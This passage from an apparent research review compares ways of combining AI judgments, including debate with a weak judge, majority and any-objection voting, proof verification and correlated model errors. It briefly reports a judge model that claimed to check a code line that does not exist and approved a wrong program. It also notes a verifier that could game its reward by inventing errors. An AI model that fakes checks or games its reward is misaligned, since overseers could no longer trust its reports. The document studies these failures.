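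The experiment covered only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show whether either failure alone is enough to remove the gain. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The figures for checking come from Claude Opus's labels of what the judge did in the transcripts, and no human reviewed those labels.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score. Someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and done about as well. A separate judge matters more when the critic might try to mislead, but the critics in this experiment could take the side they judged correct.

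### The tree and the missing special case

Two transcripts from the programming tasks show both outcomes. In each of them the critic was right and the proposer was wrong.

The first problem asks for a program that builds a tree, a set of nodes that branch out from one root. Each node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. Given a number of nodes, n, and a target, s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. The proposer's program reported failure only when s was less than n, which is too weak a test. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total is at least n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

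Without a critic, the judge approved the program after checking the three sample inputs and a trivial case with two nodes, none of which could have exposed the error. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived it again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. Three nodes give a total of at least 5, but the program would still build a tree. The judge correctly changed its verdict to "incorrect", as the program had passed only four of the ten hidden tests.

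A majority vote would have got this wrong, because the proposer and the unaided judge both considered the program correct and only the critic disagreed. The critic won because it reduced a judgement about the whole program to a small calculation that the weaker model could do.

The second problem also takes a number n, and the right answer for n = 0 is 1. The proposer's program was short:

1. Set m to 1.
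2. While m is less than n, double m.
3. Print 4 × m.

When n is 0, the program never doubles m, so it prints 4. The critic identified this case and said that the answer should be 1. (It also wrongly said that the program would print 0, but the program fails either way.) The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special case that prints 1 when n is 0. The program has no such line. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

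This objection was as short and easy to test as the one-line counterexample at n = 40, and the judge only had to follow three lines of code. So showing a judge the correct minority's argument is not enough, because the judge can write something that looks like a check without doing one.

Critics also make mistakes. The critic endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of cases, depending on the pairing. It objected to a correct one in under 2% of cases on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the right answer but objected to the proposer's identical grid because it misread a 6 as a 7. It repeated the objection after the proposer quoted the row back to it.

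### Rebuttals added nothing

In the full debate, the proposer and critic exchange speeches after the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues also ran a version without these speeches, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two versions scored about the same and led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

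This finding fits poorly with the original theory, in which repeated exchanges narrow the dispute. In these experiments, the critic usually narrowed it in one step by naming a bound or a failing input. The shorter version is also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pairing, it cost about 2 cents per problem, against 6 cents for the full debate and 3.5 cents for consultancy. The finding applies to models without debate training. Training might teach them to use later rounds better, but these experiments didn't test that.

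Giving the judge more to read doesn't by itself explain the gain either. On code, Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants, each of which produced and defended a solution. Adding the second consultant made no clear difference with the larger Qwen pair and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

Debate does not always bring such gains. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, two of the same researchers, reported an earlier experiment in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. They used smaller models, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. In some conditions, two debaters each proposed a solution, and the judge could approve both, one or neither. When both GPT-5-mini solutions to a programming problem were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time under consultancy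 and 11% under debate.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. The later paper instead attributes the result to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming benchmark, where an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. Bad tests would make sound arguments look wrong, but they don't obviously explain why the judge believed wrong debaters so much more readily than wrong consultants.

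In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend trying debate on a small set of problems with known answers. They suggest first measuring whether the critic beats the unaided judge, then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge really checks the objections. If either test fails, they expect extra rounds of rebuttal to help little.

### Arbitration against a vote in chemistry

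*Debate, Not Voting* (Chauvin and Jager, 2026) directly compares debate with voting on a task where the voters are weak and often disagree. The voters are three image-recognition programs that turn a drawing of a molecule into a line of text. On 1,000 drawings from real documents, they were right 46.0%, 43.4% and 42.4% of the time. At least one of them was right on 60.8% of the drawings, which is the highest score possible from choosing among their answers.

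A strict majority vote scored 45.9%, because often no two of the three programs agreed. A plurality vote, which used the best program's answer when all three differed, scored 52.7%. Chauvin and Jager then gave the three answers to a group of four agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. One agent described the image, one checked each answer against that description, one proposed corrections, and one decided. This system scored 61.9%, 9.2 points more than the plurality vote.

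Unlike the vote, the system had a strong model that could look at the drawing itself. The published counts show how much this may have mattered. At least one program was right on 608 drawings. Of these, the vote got 527 right and the agents got 543, only 16 more. The agents' other 76 correct answers were structures that none of the three programs had proposed. So about 7.6 points of the agents' 9.2-point lead came from new answers, and only 1.6 from choosing better among the existing ones. The agents also failed on 65 drawings that at least one program had got right.

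New answers could come from the agents' discussion, as in Carla's download, or from a strong model that reads the drawing well without any discussion. Chauvin and Jager also used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the arbiter and still beat the vote by 7.0 points, so the gain doesn't depend on having the strongest arbiter. They then removed one program at a time on 300 of the drawings. With Sonnet, the score fell by up to 5.7 points. With Opus, it never fell by more than 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Opus could apparently make up for any missing program by reading the image.

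Chauvin and Jager acknowledge that they did not test Opus alone with the drawing, or the system without its discussion or its tools. Without those tests, their result shows only that a capable model with tools can do much better than a vote among three weaker programs. The strong arbiter, rather than the arguing, may explain most of the gain.

The tools also limited what an argument could achieve. Opus's agents proposed a correction on 423 drawings, compared with 120 for Sonnet's, yet the final answer differed from the starting one on a similar number of drawings (278 for Opus and 253 for Sonnet). Chauvin and Jager credit the system's checks for stopping most of the extra proposals. Before accepting a correction, the system redrew the proposed molecule and compared it with the original image. It discarded any correction that didn't match, however well an agent had argued for it.

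## The case for acting on a single checked objection

A proof is correct only if every step is correct, and a program is correct only if it handles every permitted input. One incorrect step or mishandled input is therefore enough to reject the work. This leads to a third view of how to combine judgments, besides voting and debate. When the task is to find an error, one valid objection should decide the outcome, regardless of the number of approvals or the quality of anyone's argument.

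The difficulty is that objections can be mistaken, and the any-objection rule acts on them without a check.

### What five reviewers catch

Suppose five reviewers work independently. Each spots a given flaw with probability 0.30 and raises a false alarm about sound work with probability 0.05. A majority rejects the flawed work only if at least three of them spot the flaw:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 13.2%
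- exactly four: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 2.8%
- all five: 0.3⁵ = 0.2%

If five reviewers each independently have a 30% chance of catching a flaw, a majority vote catches it about 16% of the time, roughly half as often as one reviewer alone. A rule that rejects work after any objection misses the flaw only if all five reviewers miss it, which happens 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time, so it catches 83% of flaws. But if each reviewer also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the rule wrongly rejects 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of sound work.

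A panel can also set its threshold between one objection and a majority:

| Rule | Flaws caught | Sound work wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Five reviewers, one objection needed | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Five reviewers, two objections needed | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Five reviewers, three objections needed (majority) | 16.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring two objections catches more errors than a single reviewer does, with fewer wrong rejections. Compared with rejecting on any objection, it removes nine-tenths of the wrong rejections but misses more than two-fifths of the errors that the any-objection rule catches.

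The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 of every 100 proofs are flawed, the any-objection rule catches about seven more flaws than the two-objection rule and wrongly rejects about 16 more sound proofs. It is the better of the two if missing a flaw is more than 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a sound proof. The majority is the best of the three rules only if a wrong rejection is at least 3.6 times as bad as a miss.

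Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested intermediate thresholds with 14 models that judged feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback that drew at least four objections raised this to 30.9% and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to identify four as the best threshold, and the panel still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

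### Pessimistic verification of proofs

Huang and colleagues call the any-objection rule pessimistic verification. They compared it with majority voting on 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, checking each whole proof repeatedly. They scored each rule by the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. As the number of checks grew, majority voting's score barely changed, while the any-objection rule's score kept rising.

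Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had found the same weakness in majority voting. For that benchmark, mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by strong models. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B did little better than one quick check. Letting the model reason for longer in a single check raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. The weakest models marked nearly every step as correct, and no voting threshold can help much when none of the checks flags an error.

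Huang and colleagues' best method therefore makes the checks closer as well as more numerous:

1. A model checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, the system splits the proof in half, and the model examines each half closely.
3. The system keeps halving the parts until it reaches a set number of rounds or a minimum length.
4. It rejects the proof as soon as a round finds an error, and spends no more checks on it.

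With three rounds, each proof gets at most seven checks. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% (calculated from the published score and acceptance rate) to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Using the same number of tokens, the method also did better than letting the model reason for longer.

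Some of the proofs counted as wrongly rejected may in fact have been flawed. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eight of ten pointed to a critical error that the benchmark's graders had missed. With GPT-5, nine of 20 did, another nine pointed to minor errors, and two were nonsense. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The researchers were judging their own method, and the samples are small, but the contrast between models is large. The any-objection rule gives every reviewer a veto, so it suits panels in which even the weakest model is a good reviewer.

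### Three approvals of an open problem

An open problem, unlike a benchmark, has no known answer to check a solution against. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes an automated search for a proof about codes that let two parties communicate while an adversary erases some of their bits. The open question is what share of the communication can be erased before such a code fails, and mathematicians know that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed every claimed solution, and an objection from any one of them was enough to block it.

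The reviewers received twelve claimed solutions to the open problem. Gemini approved three, all of which gave the answer as exactly 2/3, and described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". GPT rejected all three. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times.

This is good evidence for having a second reviewer, but weaker evidence for the any-objection rule. Only Gemini approved anything, so a majority vote would also have blocked the three proofs. No expert examined the proofs, although Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

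The run also exposed a danger of giving every reviewer a veto. In ten of the twelve reviews, Claude's reply was unreadable or the call to the model failed, and the system recorded this as a refusal to approve. Those ten proofs could not have passed even if they were correct, and nothing in the output alerted the operators. A system with vetoes has to distinguish a reviewer that found an error from one that gave no readable answer.

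### When reviewers miss the same flaws

The figure of 83% assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently. In practice, some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer spots half of all flaws 55% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the panel's results change:

| Objections needed out of five | Flaws caught, independent misses | Flaws caught, shared misses |
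|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 60% |
| Two | 47% | 45% |
| Three (majority) | 16% | 30% |

The any-objection rule loses much of its advantage because extra reviewers mostly find the same easy flaws. If false alarms stay independent, it still wrongly rejects 23% of sound work. With 20 flawed proofs in every 100, it now beats the two-objection rule only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a wrong rejection, up from 2.3 times.

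Shared false alarms, by contrast, reduce the number of sound proofs that the any-objection rule rejects, because reviewers who wrongly object to the same unusual but valid steps raise their false alarms on fewer proofs. If reviewers always agree, the panel catches 30% of flaws and rejects 5% of sound proofs at every threshold, the same as one reviewer alone.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, built a model in which reviewers' votes can overlap to different degrees on good and bad work. When votes overlap more on bad work, unanimous approval can be a warning sign. They tested the model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. They used half of the items to estimate the models' error rates and overlaps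 and choose a voting threshold, then measured the loss from the committee's mistakes on the other half.

Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, where lower is better. Choosing the vote threshold based on how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is, while assuming the models' errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for overlap in their errors reduced it to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the fixed majority threshold, which a developer can do without measuring the overlap.

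Repeating a check also helps less when the runs miss the same errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applied the any-objection rule to repeated runs of one model. On competition proofs, eight runs found about 90% of the faulty steps. The paper also tested 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. A single direct check by GPT-5.5 found 13 errors, and repeating it found hardly any more.

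Changing how the model read the proofs helped more. Barkallah and colleagues had it rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument, and then check every module separately. One run found 16 of the 24 errors, and repeated runs found 17. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a panel should vary how its reviewers check a proof as well as how many reviewers it has.

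When every reviewer misses a flaw, there is no objection to act on. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) use a mathematical model to ask whether a limited number of outside checks should go to close or unanimous votes. In the model, nine voters are each wrong 20% of the time, except in the one case in ten where a bad source misleads them all. The outside checker is wrong 2% of the time.

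If the bad source makes each voter wrong 80% of the time, checking close votes works best. If it makes each voter wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Checking close votes then leaves 10.0% of all verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% when the same number of checks is made at random. Checking where the expected benefit is greatest, starting with unanimous votes, leaves 6.7% wrong.

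### Checking the objection before acting on it

Checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding it. Finding the flaw in the three-reviewer case requires doubting the right lemma and trying the right number, but confirming it takes one multiplication.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this idea in training a mathematical model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company first trained a verifier to give proofs the same scores as human experts: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. But a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing errors to justify it.

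The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors reported by the first model, the verifier, exist and justify its score. They then made the verifier's reward depend partly on this judgement. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured the improvement in quality, so the result is weaker evidence than a fresh human assessment would be.

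Shao and colleagues then used both kinds of checking to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier reviews each proof several times independently.
2. When a review reports an error, the meta-verifier assesses that report several times. The report counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review produces a valid objection, the proof gets full marks.
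5. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to a human expert.

This procedure still uses a majority vote, on whether an objection is valid rather than on whether the proof is correct. A majority often misses a subtle flaw in a long proof, but voting on the objection works well if a typical reviewer can confirm the flaw once somebody has pointed it out. The procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

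Suppose the five-reviewer example adds a checker that confirms 90% of valid objections and mistakenly confirms 10% of false alarms, independently each time. After checking, each reviewer's catch rate falls from 30% to 27%, but the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. Acting on any confirmed objection then catches 79% of flaws and wrongly rejects 2.5% of sound work. The two-objection rule had nearly the same rate of wrong rejections but caught only 47% of flaws.

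These figures depend on the checker making different mistakes from the reviewers. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case where it did not. Agarwal used AI agents to search for security flaws in widely used software and had other agents try to refute each reported flaw. All ten reviewers agreed that OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a flaw that would have helped an attacker decrypt messages. Another agent then compiled the software and ran a test, which showed that the flaw did not exist.

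Reviewers also made the opposite mistake when they unanimously dismissed a reported flaw in a colour-management library. The report was later revived, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test before any report could go out. *PROBE* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that look for bugs, likewise instructs its judges to demonstrate each reported bug on a real user input.

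A reviewer's objection should be tested, even when it comes with a detailed explanation. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models often reject correct programs, and do so more often when the prompt also asks them to explain the problem and fix it. They propose running the original program and the model's "fixed" version on the same tests, and using the results as evidence for or against the objection. This requires a good set of tests, which many real projects lack.

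Most written proofs contain nothing to run, so the checker is another model. That model can make mistakes, as gpt-oss-20B did when it dismissed a correct objection by citing a line of code that did not exist. Specific objections are safer here too, because a vague one such as "the lemma needs more justification" leaves the checker with almost the same problem the original reviewer had.

### When a wrong rejection is cheap

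The main argument against the any-objection rule is that it rejects too much good work. How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection.

A wrong rejection does little harm when a model can try again. Suppose half of a model's proofs are sound and the five reviewers from the example check each one. The table shows what happens when the model keeps trying until a proof passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the general relationship between retries and accepted errors when the checks are imperfect.

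| Rule | Attempts per accepted proof | Accepted proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.1 | 46% |
| Any objection | 2.1 | 18% |
| Any confirmed objection | 1.7 | 18% |

The any-objection rule roughly doubles the number of attempts and cuts the share of flawed proofs by more than half. Checking the objections avoids some of the extra attempts, though the checks also take some work.

Retrying is risky when the model can't solve the problem. Every attempt is flawed, and each has a 17% chance of passing all five reviewers, so on average a false proof is accepted after about six attempts. More checks reduce that risk but make it more likely that a false alarm will reject a sound proof. In their most intensive search, Shao and colleagues ran 64 checks on each proof and stopped early only when a proof passed them all. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound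 proof would pass only 4% of the time. Even at 1%, it would pass only about half the time.

The extra computation can still improve results. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revise its proofs until they passed. With their progressive checks, its score rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42, but the process used nearly eight times as many tokens. On another set of hard problems, the process sometimes turned a correct solution into a wrong one, so a false alarm can do more harm than wasting an attempt.

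Wrong rejections waste time when people have to deal with them. Agarwal reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Each report was an objection that a maintainer had to read and test. If maintainers stop reading the reports, they miss real flaws.

*Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) defends frequent false alarms in security work because a missed flaw may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. This argument is reasonable in general, but the system it defends flagged 82.7% of vulnerable programs and 86 of 102 programs (84%) in which the vulnerability had already been fixed. Since the system flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code, its objections carried no useful information, and flagging every program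 would have caught more flaws without any AI.

False alarms also matter more when flaws are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI systems that check citations, compares three rules for using the same three databases. The last column below adds what would happen if 2% of citations were faulty.

| Flag a citation if | Faulty citations flagged | Genuine citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
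| any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1 in 44 |
| fewer than half confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 1 in 25 |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 1 in 11 |

The rates come from a simplified version of the checking process, so they are less reliable than how the rules rank. The any-objection rule does badly here because a missing record is weak evidence that a paper is fake. Many genuine papers are absent from at least one database, and a failed search can look the same as a missing record.

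Strict reviewers can make the any-objection rule unusable even for proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find errors led small models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If five independent reviewers each had that false-alarm rate, the rule would reject 90% of correct proofs. The researchers had to search again for a combination of prompts that accepted more correct proofs and still caught most of the errors the earlier prompts had caught.

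## How often is the minority right, and can anyone tell?

A majority vote ignores a lone dissenter, a debate lets the dissenter argue, and the any-objection rule lets the dissenter decide. Which of these works best depends on how often dissenters are right and whether anyone can tell when they are. A large majority would rarely be wrong if models made their mistakes independently, but they often make the same ones.

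### Why models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, from a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

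Kim and colleagues found that models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Even after allowing for these factors, two accurate models were more alike in their mistakes than two weak ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than its list of companies suggests.

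One likely cause is overlap in training data. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, point out that large models learn from much of the same text, so adding another model may add little new knowledge. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, examined graduate-level science questions that four models from different developers all got wrong in the same way. The models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default.

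*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that when several missed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but with 15 models and a short list of options, some model will often be right by luck.

### The effective number of votes

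The correlation φ (phi) measures how much two models' errors overlap. It is computed from a list for each model, with a 1 for each item the model gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. φ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same items. If two models are each wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent and on about 17% when φ = 0.391.

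The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry the same information as the panel:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average over all pairs. The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging n independent measurements divides their random variation by n, but averaging can't remove variation that the measurements share. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. A hundred such judges would count as 2.52 votes, and adding more could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.56.

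Kohli (2026) measured these figures in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first two datasets in the table, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations, and in the fourth, the better of two replies. Each test used 1,000 items.

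| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (replies) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, although a user would need labelled examples to know which judge that is. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items and were wrong on about 29, or 9%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Dissent was therefore a useful sign that the majority might be wrong, though it didn't show that the dissenter was right.

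In the first three datasets, the "correct" label is the one that most of 100 people chose, which is a problem for a study of minorities. If 55 people read a sentence one way and 45 another, nine models that side with the 45 all count as wrong. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. Kohli responds that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli also points to RewardBench, which doesn't take its answers from a crowd's majority. The panel was worth fewer votes there than on any of the other three datasets.

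Choosing models from different companies helped little. The two most similar judges on MNLI were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60), compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.456. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much bigger panel on the same three collections of human labels and found that it did no better, with 32 judges worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. For predicting how human opinion divides rather than which label wins, though, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 people. Li and colleagues also found that replacing one or two of the strongest judges, whose errors overlapped, with weaker but different ones raised the accuracy of panels of five and seven by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

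A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 votes but outperformed each combination. In *SLMJury* (2026), however, the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, at three times the cost.

Li and Hai give a formula for the error rate that would remain with unlimited judges. Their correlation scale differs from φ, and typical models from different families score about 0.6 on it. At that level, a group of judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. Combining repeated runs of a single model helps even less. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, reports a correlation of 0.96 between calls that were each right about 60% of the time.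 A majority vote of three was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the errors had been independent.

### Shared failures do less harm when wrong answers differ

φ records only whether each model was wrong. It treats two models as alike when both miss a question, even if one answers 225 and the other 560. Models whose wrong answers differ can fail together without outvoting the right answer, unlike reviewers who give yes-or-no verdicts on a proof.

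That may be why Liu's results on competition mathematics are much better than Kohli's on labels. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, a vote among four models from different developers scored 70.0%, while a vote over 32 samples from one of them scored 43.3%. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula above, the 32 samples are worth 1.45 independent votes and the four models are worth 1.66. When Liu compared panels of equal size and equal average accuracy, the panels of distinct models still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

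The four models never all gave the same wrong answer in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. They did so on 3% of graduate science questions and on 14% of questions in a general-knowledge test, where most questions offer ten options. Unanimous answers in that test were right only 70% of the time, compared with 99.5% on a standard set of maths problems. Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability.

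### How often a lone dissenter is right

As a baseline, suppose three models answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. When they split two to one, the dissenter is right with probability 1 − p. If each model is right 75% of the time, for example, the dissenter is right in a quarter of the splits.

*Minority Sentinel* reports almost exactly this rate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks on subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 (25.5%). The majority vote scored 74.3%, and always choosing correctly between majority and minority would have scored 84.3%.

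The paper attributes these lost answers to shared errors, but independent errors would produce about the same overall rate. This comparison is rough because most of the questions had more than two options. The models also discussed each question for two rounds before their answers counted. Some correct dissenters may have given in by then, and others may have won over the majority, so the figure doesn't show how often a dissenter is right before discussion.

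How often the minority was right also varied widely, from 14% on a test of pronoun reference to 47% on a test of common sense, so a single figure would be misleading for both tests.

Reviewers looking for errors are a different case, because they miss flaws much more often than they invent them. The reviewers in the earlier example each catch a flaw 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Exactly one of three such reviewers objects in 44.1% of flawed proofs (3 × 0.3 × 0.7²) and 13.5% of sound ones (3 × 0.05 × 0.95²). A lone objector is therefore right 45% of the time if one proof in five is flawed, and 77% of the time if half are.

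A two-to-one split is therefore weaker evidence for the majority when models review a proof than when they answer a question. This calculation assumes independent reviewers with known error rates, but real panels rarely have either.

In a large panel, some disagreement is normal even when the majority is very likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers disagree with it about 61% of the time. A system that escalated every such disagreement would mostly recheck correct answers.

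### Picking out the correct dissenter

Recovering a dissenter's correct answers would be valuable even if the dissenter is right only a quarter of the time. *Minority Sentinel* tests several ways to do this on its 686 splits. In the table, a rescue replaces a wrong majority answer with the right one, and a regression does the reverse.

| Who decides a two-to-one split | Rescues | Regressions | Change in accuracy (points) |
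|---|---|---|---|
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the whole discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| A trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| A perfect selector | 175 | 0 | +10.0 |

Always siding with the dissenter would lose far more correct answers than it gained, even if the true number of regressions is below 511. That figure assumes that the majority was right whenever the dissenter was wrong, but in some splits both may have been wrong.

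GPT-4o recovered more correct minority answers than the classifier did, but it overturned too many correct majorities. This counts against the idea that a judge can just read the arguments and tell which is better. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and it could use only the discussion, with no way to run calculations or look anything up.

The classifier is a small statistical program that uses 22 features of each discussion, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and how often the models endorsed one another's reasoning. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but without them the gain fell only from 1.71 points to 1.43. The classifier did best on school maths, where it recovered 11 of the 16 correct answers that had been outvoted and didn't turn any correct answer into a wrong one.

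The classifier's gain of 1.7 points is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoff for overturning a vote separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's correct answers. With a single cutoff for all six benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.08 points. The classifier also left 136 of the 175 correct dissenters outvoted.

### When nobody has the right answer

Selecting among the models' answers can't help if none of them is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens. They gave 150 competition maths problems to three open models and took a majority vote over 16 responses from each model. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 responses was right in only 43% of cases (95% interval: 32% to 56%), and none was right in the other 57%.

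Ma and Zhang then collected eight further attempts at each problem and replaced the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The attempts came from one of three sources:

- more reasoning by the same model
- programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran
- reasoning by a second model

The table shows the net change in accuracy, in percentage points, as the required agreement rises. The last two rows are averages over three pairs of models.

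| Source of the eight attempts | 5 agree | 6 agree | 7 agree | All 8 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and in 60% the attempts were too scattered to agree on any answer.

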